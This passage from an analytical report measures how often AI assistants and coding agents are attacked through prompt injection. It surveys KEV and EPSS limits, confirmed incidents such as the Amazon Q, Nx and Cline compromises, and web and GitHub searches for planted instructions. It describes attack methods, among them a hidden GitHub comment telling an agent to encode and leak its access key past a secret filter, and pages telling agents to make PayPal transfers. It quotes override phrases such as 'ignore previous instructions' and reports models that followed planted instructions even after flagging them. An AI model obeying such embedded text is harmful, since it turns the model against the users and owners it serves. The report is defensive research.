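The requirement for an action is the most obvious obstacle. The catalogue exists mainly to make organisations repair their systems, but a server-side fix leaves them nothing to install. Dutch IT Channel's *Kritiek zero-daylek in Microsoft 365 Copilot gedicht* reported that this was the case for the Copilot flaw CVE-2026-42824.

Still, the rules don't completely exclude hosted products. CISA accepts removing a product as a response to a flaw, and in November 2026 it listed a flaw in Idunno.AntiCsrf, an abandoned software library that will probably never get a fix. Help Net Security's *Exploited* (2026) reports that the security company Mandiant advised users to replace the library. The instructions for one Langflow entry refer agencies to separate guidance for cloud services. CISA could list an assistant and tell agencies to stop using it or to check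 for stolen data, but it would first need evidence of an attack.

### Forecasts of exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a particular flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, updates the scores daily. The scores come from a statistical model that links known facts about flaws, such as the affected product and whether attack code is public, to attacks that sensors have recorded.

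CVE-2026-26133, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, has an EPSS score of 0.004. If EPSS is accurate, attackers will exploit about four out of every 1,000 flaws with that score within a month. If the risk stayed the same each month, the chance of exploitation over a year would be 1 − 0.996¹², or about 4.7%.

The low score may have little to do with how well Copilot resists attack. Sensors mostly detect suspicious requests to servers and network devices, and they would not distinguish an email asking Copilot to collect some files from any other email. If such attacks rarely appear in the data, the model can't learn to predict them. Also, nobody can exploit a flaw in a hosted service once the vendor has fixed it, so the correct forecast is close to zero even if attackers exploited the flaw heavily the month before.

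The scores for Langflow's flaws show the limits of EPSS even where sensors work well. SIRP's *CVE-2026-0770 on CISA KEV* gives a score of 10.37% for a flaw that attackers are known to have used. CVE-2026-0768 had a score of 2.3% when GCVE recorded its exploitation, although that was higher than the scores of 82% of flaws. Neither case proves the model wrong, since unlikely events sometimes happen. EPSS helps a company with thousands of unpatched flaws decide which to fix first. It isn't meant to measure the security of a whole product, and each score covers one numbered flaw, not the similar ones that researchers or attackers may find next.

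### How soon attacks follow disclosure

Published estimates of the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation vary widely. Lbath and colleagues found a median of 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. VulnCheck, a company that keeps its own list of exploited flaws, gives a median of 80 days for early 2026. Mandiant's estimate for 2025 is minus 7 days, which would mean attacks came before the fix.

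Most of the gap between the medians could come from which flaws each one includes. Lbath and colleagues measured the time from CVE record to KEV listing only for flaws that CISA listed within 90 days. Suppose evidence of attacks on five flaws appears after 1, 3, 80, 200 and 400 days. The median is 80 days, but leaving out the flaws that took more than 90 days lowers it to 3. The 90-day limit makes recent years comparable with earlier ones, because a flaw published in June 2026 can't yet have taken 400 days, but it also excludes every flaw that took longer.

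Mandiant measures the time from a patch's release to the first observed attack, and it reports the mean rather than the median. A few attacks long before a patch can pull the mean below zero. If attackers exploit three flaws 10 days after the patch and a fourth 58 days before it, the mean is (10 + 10 + 10 − 58) / 4, or −7 days, even though three of the four attacks came after the patch.

The sources also disagree about whether attacks are getting faster. Mandiant's mean time to exploit was 63 days in 2018 and 2019 and 5 days in 2023. Sysdig cites the Zero Day Clock project, whose median fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Lbath and colleagues found no trend, with 24% to 30% of each year's entries listed on or before the day of the CVE record. But their series starts in 2022, and most of Mandiant's decline was over by 2023, so attacks may have sped up greatly before 2023 and changed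 less since.

Two Langflow flaws span most of this range. Attackers exploited CVE-2026-33017 within a day. For CVE-2026-33497, CrowdSec first saw an attempt on 19 August, 152 days after the advisory and five weeks after someone published a ready-made test for scanners. CrowdSec had released its detection rule only on 3 August, so it could have missed earlier attempts.

These intervals don't mean much for hosted assistants, because the vendor has usually fixed the flaw before anyone publishes it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft patched the last ReLeak flaw on 15 November, 18 days before the researchers' article. Anyone who learned of the attack from the article was too late to use it, so any real attack would have had to come before the patch, from someone who had found the flaw independently. There could not have been a wave of copycat attacks like the one that made exploitation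 of Langflow so easy to observe.

### Databases of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports of harm or near-harm involving AI systems. People submit articles, mostly press reports, and editors decide which events qualify. An incident doesn't need a CVE number or an action for users to take, so the database can cover events that CISA's rules exclude. But it only includes attacks that somebody notices and writes about, so a theft that the victim never discovers won't appear.

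The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor that relies more on automation. It groups news articles into events and uses AI to explain why each is an "incident", in which harm took place, or a "hazard", in which it could have.

The OECD incident monitor's 2024 entry *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* covers flaws that Johann Rehberger and other researchers found. Rehberger demonstrated that an attacker could combine prompt injection with invisible characters to get data out of Copilot. The monitor's explanation wrongly describes this demonstration as a "realized" attack that "directly led to unauthorized data theft".

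The monitor treated CoSnitch the same way two years later. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* classes it as an incident partly because researchers had "actively demonstrated" it, although Varonis had seen no evidence that anyone exploited it. Both entries label their explanations as AI-generated and carry a notice that they don't represent the OECD's official views, but a reader who only counted incidents would see neither warning.

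News headlines can make research demonstrations look like real attacks. The headline of TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* refers to a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", but the article explains that researchers developed the ReLeak attacks and found no evidence of real ones. Software that sorts articles by their headlines would probably record this one as a real attack.

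Incident databases miss attacks that never reach the news, and they may count a demonstration as an attack because the press covered it. To use them as evidence of exploitation, a buyer would have to open each entry and check whether there was a victim.

### Confirmed attacks through assistants

Attackers have used assistants and agents against real targets. The cases below exclude attacks in which the attacker used their own AI model, because the AI was then working for the person who controlled it. The Hacker News reported one such campaign, in which a Chinese-speaking attacker had the model DeepSeek choose and attack targets.

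In July 2025 an attacker exploited a badly configured build system to put a hidden instruction into an official release of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The instruction told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that an error kept the added code from running and that no customer resources were affected. The public learned of the attack about a week later, after the attacker contacted the news site 404 Media.

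The following month, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. The malicious code searched each victim's computer for Claude Code, Gemini's command-line tool or Amazon Q. It then prompted any assistant it found to look for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, with the usual permission checks turned off. The code posted what it stole in public projects on the victims' GitHub accounts, and users noticed within hours. The attackers had got in through Nx's automated build process, not through the assistants.

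The attacker who compromised Cline in February 2026 seems to have got in through an AI agent. Cline is a coding agent whose developers used another agent, based on Claude, to sort problem reports on GitHub. On 9 February the security researcher Adnan Khan published a method for taking over the sorting agent by hiding instructions in a report's title, and eventually obtaining the keys for publishing Cline. Eight days later, someone used a stolen key to publish a version of Cline that also installed an unrelated agent, OpenClaw. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours. The attack was detected because of the unexpected extra program, which anyone who inspected the public package could see.

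In August 2025, attackers stole access keys from Drift, Salesloft's hosted chat agent for company websites. They used the keys to copy customer data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts, and Google's threat researchers made the theft public. The attackers didn't have to deceive Drift's language model, because the keys already gave them the access that customers had granted to Drift. The theft didn't fit the KEV catalogue either, because it involved stolen keys rather than a numbered flaw in a product.

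The hijacked Langflow agents of June 2026 belong with these cases, and they became known because Sysdig was monitoring a server. All five attacks left evidence outside an assistant's conversations, such as in a public package, on GitHub or in another company's systems. None began with an email that made a hosted assistant send out its user's data, the attack that EchoLeak and ReLeak demonstrated. That may be because criminals have easier methods, or because such a theft would leave little evidence for outsiders to find.

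### Legal duties to report attacks

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

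The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. CISA's definition is similar but mentions executing code, so a theft by injected email should fit the Act's definition more easily. A vendor must still report an actively exploited vulnerability if it fixes the flaw on its own servers.

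It is less clear whether the duty applies to hosted assistants. The Act covers "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software sold in the EU, along with any remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and the product needs to perform one of its functions. Claude Code runs on the user's machine and needs a model to work, so the Act probably covers both the program and Anthropic's servers behind it. The same reasoning would apply to a ChatGPT phone app. An assistant available only through a web browser is probably outside the Act, which largely leaves stand-alone online services to other EU laws. Since most large vendors offer both apps and websites, they may have to report a flaw that affects both.

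EU data-protection law applies regardless of how people access the assistant. An organisation responsible for personal data must report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. When a company's employees use a hosted assistant, the company is often the responsible organisation, and the vendor must tell it about any breach the vendor discovers.

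Neither law guarantees a public list of attacks, because companies report to authorities, which don't have to publish every report. The deadlines also start only when a company becomes aware of an attack, so a vendor that searches its logs carefully will probably have more to report than one that rarely looks.

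## Searches of the web for planted attacks

Incident records include an attack only if somebody notices a victim. Researchers can also search public web pages for instructions that attackers have hidden in them, whether or not an assistant ever obeyed them. Several teams published such searches in 2026, counting attempts rather than successful attacks. An attempt succeeds only if an assistant reads the hidden text, follows it and has enough access to carry out the instruction.

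### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed count of planted attacks in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which they had collected from research papers and attack reports and then varied. They also ran similar searches on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, to reach servers that Common Crawl may miss.

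The phrases turned up 31,206 times, often in tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. The researchers sorted the matches into groups, inspected samples and reviewed the unresolved ones individually. They kept a match only if the text worked as an instruction to an AI system, which left 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages.

Only the Common Crawl part can give a rate, because Censys and Shodan returned nothing but pages that matched. It contained 9,676 affected pages:

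9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 per million

Those pages were on just 285 hosts, an average of 34 pages each, so a site owner who adds one line to every page can raise the count considerably.

About 70% of the instances were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments in its code or the headers a server sends before it. Others used tiny letters or text in the background colour, bringing the hidden share to about 87%. The wording was repetitive, with 54 templates covering 95% of cases. The most common template, with 3,504 instances, was a command for the AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers.

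| Aim | Instances | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | return random numbers |
| Content protection | 4,093 | do not train on this text |
| Bot detection | 3,096 | include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | drop the current task and do another |
| Reputation | 1,521 | recommend this product |
| Data theft | 13 | reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

The numbers add up to more than 15,387 because some instructions had several aims. Unlike EchoLeak, most of the instructions were not attacks on an assistant's user. Site operators wrote 81% of those in the Common Crawl part, often to annoy or turn away programs that copy web pages. Less than 2% came from visitors' comments. Nine of the 13 attempts at data theft targeted only the system prompt (the vendor's hidden instructions to the model), and the other four targeted secrets.

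Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models would follow 100 of the instructions by putting each on its own page and asking 13 models to summarise the pages. They supplied each page in four formats, for 5,200 trials, and read every answer. Models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for the three smallest models given plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that shows a passage was hidden, so the instruction looks like ordinary content.

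Two closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, followed planted instructions in 5 of 800 trials. When models received everything the server had sent, they followed the instructions in only 0.2% of trials. That rate is less reassuring, since about a quarter of the trials produced no usable answer, mainly because the input was too long. In six trials, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

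These trials tested the instructions that people had planted, which were mostly crude. How a model responds to an order to print random numbers may not predict whether it would follow a carefully written email or hand over a password.

### Google, Forcepoint and Unit 42

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. Google looked for well-known phrases, used Gemini to judge the purpose of each passage, and had people check the results. It classified pranks, attempts to influence search results and requests to stay away separately from malicious instructions, which tried to steal data or destroy files.

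Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The post doesn't give the number of cases, so it is hard to tell whether the rise is more than chance. Counts of rare, unrelated events vary by roughly their square root. An increase from 25 cases to 33 could easily be chance, because the difference between two such counts typically varies by 7 or 8 even if the underlying rate hasn't changed, but an increase from 2,500 to 3,300 would be far too large to be chance.

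Google found few advanced attacks. It didn't see significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used that research at scale. It thought one instruction to delete all the files on a user's machine was unlikely to succeed, but it reported no tests of whether assistants would obey the instructions it found.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes a search that the security company Forcepoint published in the same week. Forcepoint also searched for phrases, including "If you are an LLM", and found pages written to make AI agents pay money. One contained complete instructions for a PayPal transfer, and another directed agents to a Stripe donation link. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint thought templates shared between sites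 pointed to organised tools.

Some of these pages may have been counted before. In March, *Fooling AI Agents*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, had described a page with instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal and another with a Stripe donation link in its metadata. Unit 42 used data collected by the company's own systems to count web text written to give orders to a language model, and described 12 cases in addition to a scam advertisement.

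The advertisement offered military glasses at a fake discount, and its page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. The attacker repeated the instruction in several languages, split it into pieces and encoded it so that it was readable only after the page loaded. This took more effort than most of the attacks Google found, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed ad reviewer.

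Unit 42 reports that attackers sought irrelevant output in 28.6% of its cases, tried to destroy data in 14.2% and tried to get past AI moderation in 9.5%. It doesn't give the total number of cases; the percentages would roughly fit as few as 21 (six, three and two), but could also come from many more. Unit 42 rated severity by what the attacker wanted, because it had little information about which methods worked. It therefore rated a hidden comment with instructions for AI systems to delete their databases as critical, without any evidence that a system had done so.

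### Links that plant recommendations

In February 2026 Microsoft reported on attempts to influence what assistants remember. Some companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, using the same kind of link as Reprompt. The prompt includes a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it may favour the company in later conversations.

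Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to alter an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The companies didn't need much skill, because free tools generate the links.

Microsoft used a fictional website to show such a link adding an entry to an assistant's memory. It wrote that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. It gave customers a search query to find employees who had clicked on these links, but it didn't publish how many people had clicked or how many memories had changed. The study shows that companies were trying this and that it could work, but not how often it worked.

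The same planted recommendation could help a company with one assistant's users and hurt it with another's. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) tested seven models in more than 4,500 trials. The models recommended wireless earbuds using 40 documents, one of which contained a hidden instruction to promote a brand. Compared with trials without the instruction, GPT models recommended the brand 23 percentage points more often, while Claude Sonnet recommended it 18 points less often and Claude Opus 46 points less often.

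### Hidden text on GitHub

The most important follow-up is *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, November 2026). It searched GitHub, where coding agents read text that anyone with an account can post. Both authors work at Radware, the company that found ShadowLeak.

The first search used 3,721 phrases on one month of GitHub posts. Removing the output of AI review tools and text by project owners left 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms. Many of these were ordinary English, such as "new instructions", or security reports that quoted an attack. Phrase searches work badly on GitHub because so many users discuss prompt injection there.

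The researchers therefore searched for hidden text instead of particular wording. GitHub doesn't display comments in a post's code, but an agent that receives the raw text can read them. Of 142.7 million problem reports, proposed changes and comments, mostly from August 2025 to September 2026, 4.9 million contained hidden text. Two AI models narrowed these down, a program removed text that came from projects' own templates, and people reviewed the remaining 5,251 items.

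That left 2,281 posts with hidden text for AI agents. Two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents. Nakibly and Babo counted a text as an attack only if it tried to make somebody else's agent act against its owner's interests. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million posts. The AI models had labelled 1,019 of the reviewed items as attacks, but human review found that only 32 of those were real.

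The 43 attacks were rarer than planted instructions on the web, but many were more precisely targeted. More than half were aimed at an agent that the project ran, and 19 were attempts to steal secrets such as access keys. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only from the project's setup files. In July 2026, for example, someone posted an ordinary-looking problem report to Google's Gemini CLI project. A hidden comment in the report told the project's duplicate-checking agent to encode its access key so that GitHub's filter for secrets would not recognise it, then copy it to a place where a later step might reveal it.

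Other attacks were petty. One account planted 11 of the 43 to try to make visiting agents give its projects stars, GitHub's version of likes.

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. When the researchers removed the hidden comments before the model read the text, none worked. A project loses little by using this defence, because its human readers can't see the comments anyway. The replay doesn't show whether any of the attacks worked on the agents they were meant for.

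### What the searches miss

A search for known phrases finds only attacks that contain them. It would probably have missed EchoLeak's email, because Aim had worded it as a request to a human reader. It would probably also have missed one of the GitHub attacks, a request for a new feature in a small game program. In hidden text, the requester asked the coding agent to award them a million points whenever someone used the feature, and to keep this secret during review. The hidden text read like any other request, and the researchers found it only because it was hidden.

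Some attacks contain no instructions for a phrase search to find. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes research in which the attacker falsifies facts the agent relies on, such as who wrote a comment or which button is which. The agent continues with the user's task but presses the wrong button or runs a stranger's command. Khodayari and colleagues also expect to have missed instructions that were disguised or written in other languages, and call their count a lower bound.

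The searches also covered only some of the places where an attacker could leave instructions. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login, which excludes most social media. Infobae's *Google escaneó la web buscando trampas para los agentes de IA* (2026) notes that this leaves out LinkedIn, Facebook and X, where many companies' agents will work. Google announced a separate study of social media but apparently had not published it by early December 2026.

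The closest substitute is a student paper on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Keane (2026) classified 10% of 137,014 items there as injections. The paper is weak evidence, partly because its figures are inconsistent. Keane reports a higher rate of 18.85% in an earlier sample and attributes it to a single account, but the accompanying counts (4,209 of 47,735 items) give 8.8%. Agents' posts on Moltbook may also have little in common with people's posts on LinkedIn.

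None of these studies searched the text of private emails or shared documents, although EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ReLeak all arrived by email. Microsoft examined only the links in email traffic. The GitHub study excluded instructions in the visible title of a post, so it would not have counted Khan's published method for taking over Cline's sorting agent or the attack on Claude Code Security Review, both of which used a title.

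Monthly snapshots of the web over-represent people who leave their planted instructions up for a long time. Of the affected pages that Khodayari and colleagues could find in an archive from a year earlier, 66% already contained a planted instruction then. Someone protecting a website has no reason to take the text down, but a thief may remove it as soon as it has worked. If an archive saves each page once a month at a random moment, it will always catch an instruction that stays up all year, but it has only about a 1 in 30 chance of catching one that stays up for a day.

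### How common and how skilled open attacks are

Within these limits, the studies agree fairly well that planted instructions on public pages are real but rare, that most are crude, and that many come from site owners or businesses rather than criminals. The people behind the GitHub attacks and the scam advertisement put more work in, and they targeted systems that could give them something valuable, such as an access key or approval for an advertisement.

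Planted instructions seem to be much more common where the writer expects an AI reader and has something to gain. Nakibly and Babo cite a study that found them in about 1% of résumés, more than 1,000 times the rate for web pages. Kaspersky's Securelist article *What is prompt injection?* explains that applicants hide this text from human recruiters while trying to impress the software that screens them. Planting instructions on ordinary web pages could also become more worthwhile as more assistants can make payments or open company files.

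The web figures also give a rough idea of how often an assistant would come across a planted instruction by chance. An assistant that reads 100 random pages a day reads 36,500 a year. At 8 affected pages per million, it would meet one about every three and a half years, most likely a prank or a notice to scrapers. Only 10 pages contained attempts at data theft. Even if all 10 were in the Common Crawl part, that is one page in 120 million. At that rate, a single user would meet one less than once in 3,000 years, but a million such users would together meet about 300 a year. These estimates don't cover targeted attacks, such as an instruction emailed to a chosen employee.

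## What silence shows when attacks can go unseen

Outsiders can't search private mailboxes for planted instructions, so the public depends on what vendors and researchers write about email attacks when they announce a fix. Most announcements of Copilot flaws included some version of "there is no evidence of exploitation".

### What "no evidence of exploitation" can mean

A vendor can truthfully write this sentence because no customer has complained, even if nobody at the company has looked for attacks. Another vendor can write it after searching a year of stored records for traces of the attack and finding none. The researchers who found the flaw can write it without access to any of the vendor's records. Only the search is strong evidence, but the wording can be identical in all three cases.

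Some of Microsoft's statements about EchoLeak went further than saying there was no evidence of exploitation. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that its customers were unaffected, and thanked Aim for reporting the flaw "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said in its disclosure that attackers had not exploited the flaw. Gruss, of Aim Security, was more careful, telling Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence that anyone had targeted customers, but also that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk until recently.

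Microsoft could have known that nobody had exploited EchoLeak only if it had complete records of what Copilot had sent out since the flaw appeared and a reliable way to recognise theft in them. It may have had both, since it runs Copilot and the Teams service that passed the data on. None of these statements mentions a search, though Microsoft may have searched without saying so, perhaps to avoid telling attackers which traces it looks for.

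For CoSnitch, Varonis wrote that it "has seen no evidence that the attack has been exploited in the wild". Varonis doesn't run Copilot, so this covers only what Varonis could see. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* turned this into a general statement that "there was no evidence of active exploitation in the wild", without naming anyone who had looked. United Nations University attributes the statement to both Microsoft and Varonis, without describing a search. A reader could easily count these three statements as three confirmations.

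Reports sometimes present a lack of evidence of exploitation as proof that none occurred. The Next Web reported that Microsoft fixed SearchLeak "before it was exploited in the wild", then in the same sentence gave the company's weaker statement that there was no evidence of malicious use. Other announcements don't address past exploitation. The Varonis article on Reprompt says that the patch helps prevent future exploitation but doesn't discuss the months before the patch.

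### Why a theft can leave little trace

An ordinary break-in often leaves a malicious program on a disk, where investigators can find it later, but an attack like EchoLeak doesn't need one. The attacker sends an email whose harmful part is a few sentences that a mail filter has little reason to stop. Attacks that start with a link can also get past filters. The Next Web points out that a filter that checks the reputation of websites would have passed the SearchLeak link because it led to Microsoft's own site.

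The assistant then collects the data with the victim's access rights. If an employee may read the sales forecasts, a record that Copilot opened them for that employee looks normal. Investigators of an ordinary break-in might look for a login from an unfamiliar country or an account opening files it had never opened before, but the attacker here never logs in. RovoBlast used the research agent in Atlassian's assistant to fetch internal content and post it externally in a single run. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports that the audit trail resembled ordinary research activity.

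The stolen data leaves through a service that the organisation already allows. Copilot Personal routinely fetches web pages, and Varonis found that the request carrying stolen data in CoSnitch looked the same to network monitoring as any other page fetch. The researchers also encoded the data first, turning a readable password into a string of letters and digits that a password filter might miss.

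The Varonis researchers warn that the starting prompt in Reprompt doesn't reveal which data the attacker took, because most of the instructions came later from the attacker's server. Instructions planted in the assistant's memory are even harder to notice. In CoSnitch, according to Varonis, planting them created no log entry that security tools would flag, and the only record was on a memory page that users rarely open.

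The victim usually has no reason to start looking. The stolen files are still in place, and the assistant has produced a plausible answer.

### What customers can look up afterwards

Microsoft 365 Copilot creates an audit record for each exchange. According to Microsoft, the record includes who used Copilot, when and in which program, and which files and emails it opened. It also has a field for prompt injections that Microsoft detected in those files and emails. This field is useful for counting attacks that Microsoft recognised, but EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier, so the field would presumably have been negative for a successful theft using EchoLeak.

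The audit record omits the text of the question and the answer. The Microsoft employee davidrobbins (2026) explains in *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* that this text is in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, and that investigators have to retrieve it with a separate search tool. Keeping the text separate makes sense because, according to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, administrators could otherwise read employees' private questions, and an attacker who took over an administrator's account could harvest them.

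Microsoft keeps Copilot audit records for 180 days by default. A customer who began searching on 11 June 2025, when Microsoft announced EchoLeak, could therefore have looked back only to 13 December 2024. Microsoft had launched Copilot in March 2023, and the public doesn't know when the flaw first appeared.

The stored conversations may not go back any further. Until June 2026, a company's retention rules did not consistently cover every Copilot app, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Retention support expanded to all supported Microsoft Copilot apps*. Microsoft's *Separate Retention policies for Copilots and AI Apps* (2026) describes a change that also lets companies delete Copilot conversations sooner than other messages. Quick deletion protects employees' privacy and limits what an attacker can steal, but it also destroys evidence of earlier thefts. Retention rules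 and legal holds don't cover Copilot's memories, so investigators can find an instruction planted there only until somebody deletes it.

For a time, the audit records themselves were incomplete. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording that it had opened it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user could cause this just by asking Copilot not to link to the file. Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had reported the same problem a year earlier. Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August 2025, but that it would not issue a CVE record and had no plans to tell customers.

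Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that the gap affected files in SharePoint Online, where many companies keep their documents. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak three months before it closed this gap, so a customer searching the audit log for EchoLeak thefts would have been using records from a period when Copilot could open a file without logging it.

OpenAI offers logs to organisations on its Enterprise and Edu plans but keeps them for only 30 days, so customers who want a longer history must download them continuously. A customer who had only those 30 days of logs and learned of ShadowLeak on 3 September 2025, the day Radware heard about the fix, could have looked back to 4 August. OpenAI had fixed the flaw at about that time, so the logs would have covered almost none of the vulnerable period.

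Anthropic's business customers can export a live stream of events from Claude Cowork. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the export sends nothing until an administrator sets it up, and in current versions it omits prompts, responses and tool inputs by default. Each event has an ID that links it to the prompt that triggered it, so if a company also records tool inputs, an investigator could see that a request to summarise an email led Claude to contact an unrelated website. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a beta option that gives Enterprise customers full transcripts, except for Claude Code on the web and sessions that run through other companies' cloud services.

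Google's *Access Gemini Audit logs using the Reporting API* (2025) shows that Gemini's logs list the user's action, the app and the feature. A separate tool can preserve conversations in the Gemini app even if the user deletes them, but it doesn't cover Gemini's features inside Gmail and Docs (Google, 2026), where the assistant works directly with other people's text. According to a Google notice reproduced by devicebase, Google logs each time Gemini reads a Gmail message for a user, which would at least give an investigator a list of emails to check.

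A useful search of old records would need the text the assistant read, because an injected instruction is in the email or web page rather than in the user's question. It would also need the full web addresses the assistant had opened since the exposure window began. Some companies could build such an archive themselves. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Google has proposed storing Gemini Enterprise logs in a database, where administrators could find the exact past text behind a security alert.

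Investigators also have to know what to search for. It is probably easier to search for data leaving than for the attack coming in, because an attacker can word an email in countless ways, whereas the data in EchoLeak had to pass through one Teams service. For SearchLeak, Varonis advises watching for unusual requests to Bing's image service, according to The Next Web. Microsoft runs Teams and Bing, so it could search for both patterns across all customers if it has kept the records.

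### How many attacks silence rules out

Suppose attackers carry out N thefts through an assistant. Somebody notices each theft with probability d, the detection probability, and a theft that somebody has noticed becomes public with probability r. The chance that any one theft becomes public is d × r. If the thefts are independent, the chance that none becomes public is:

(1 − dr)^N

Nobody has published measurements of d or r for AI assistants, so the values in these examples are invented. If d = 0.01 and r = 0.5, one theft in 200 becomes public. The chance of silence is then 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, after 100 thefts and about 5% after 600. Silence therefore rules out more than about 600 thefts at 95% confidence, but 100 thefts could easily have gone unreported.

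The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when dr is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − dr is about −dr, so the chance of silence falls to 5% when N is about 3/(dr). In this example, N is about 3/0.005 = 600. The next table gives exact results for other values.

| Chance that someone notices a theft (d) | Chance that a noticed theft becomes public (r) | Thefts needed before silence has less than a 5% chance |
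|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 11 |
| 10% | 50% | 59 |
| 10% | 5% | 598 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5,990 |

Good detection doesn't help the public much if the people who notice an attack keep quiet. A company that notices 10% of thefts and publishes 5% of those informs outsiders of only 0.5% of thefts, the same share as if it noticed 1% and published half.

The formula also assumes that each theft gives defenders a separate chance to notice something. That assumption fails when every theft goes through the same blind spot. A classifier that can't recognise one way of wording an attack will miss every copy worded that way. The gap in Copilot's audit log was this kind of blind spot for customers who relied on the log.

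Suppose there is a 50% chance that an attack method is completely invisible. If it isn't, somebody notices each theft with probability 2%. The average detection probability is still 1%, and half of noticed thefts still become public. With 600 thefts, the chance of silence is now:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

The independent formula gave 5%. Even with a million thefts, the answer stays at 50%, because nearly all of the remaining chance of silence comes from the possibility that the method is invisible, which silence cannot rule out however many attacks there are.

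### How much silence should change a buyer's mind

A buyer may care more about whether anyone exploited a particular flaw than about the number of thefts. With a starting estimate, the buyer can calculate the probability that the flaw was exploited using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose attackers exploited 200 of 1,000 similar flaws, so the starting estimate for each is 20%. The other 800 produce no reports of attacks, assuming nobody mistakes a demonstration for a real attack. Some of the 200 may also produce no reports, and their number depends on how often the public misses an attack campaign.

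| | If the public misses nine campaigns in ten | If the public misses one campaign in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited, but no reports | 180 | 20 |
| Never exploited | 800 | 800 |
| Share exploited among flaws with no reports | 180/980 ≈ 18% | 20/820 ≈ 2% |

The same silence therefore lowers the probability from 20% to 18% in one case and to about 2% in the other. The buyer's conclusion depends almost entirely on the miss rate, which buyers can't learn from the phrase "no evidence of exploitation". A vendor would help buyers estimate that rate by saying which records it searched and how far back they went.

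The public is more likely to miss a small campaign than a large one. If one theft in 200 becomes public, independently of the others, the public would miss a campaign of 20 thefts about 90% of the time (0.995²⁰) and a campaign of 460 thefts about 10% of the time. The two columns of the table could therefore describe the same assistant and the same logs, with attackers robbing 20 people in one case and 460 in the other. But if there is also a 50% chance that the method is invisible, the miss rate can't fall below 50%, however large the campaign. Silence could then lower the 20% estimate only to about 11%.

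### A search of old records for ordinary software

To test how much attack activity goes unseen in ordinary software, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras looked for zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before it becomes public. Their study, published in 2012, found that these attacks lasted 312 days on average. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Studying Zero-Day Attacks* (2012), zero-day attacks are rare and unlikely to show up on decoy systems. The researchers therefore used records from real computers.

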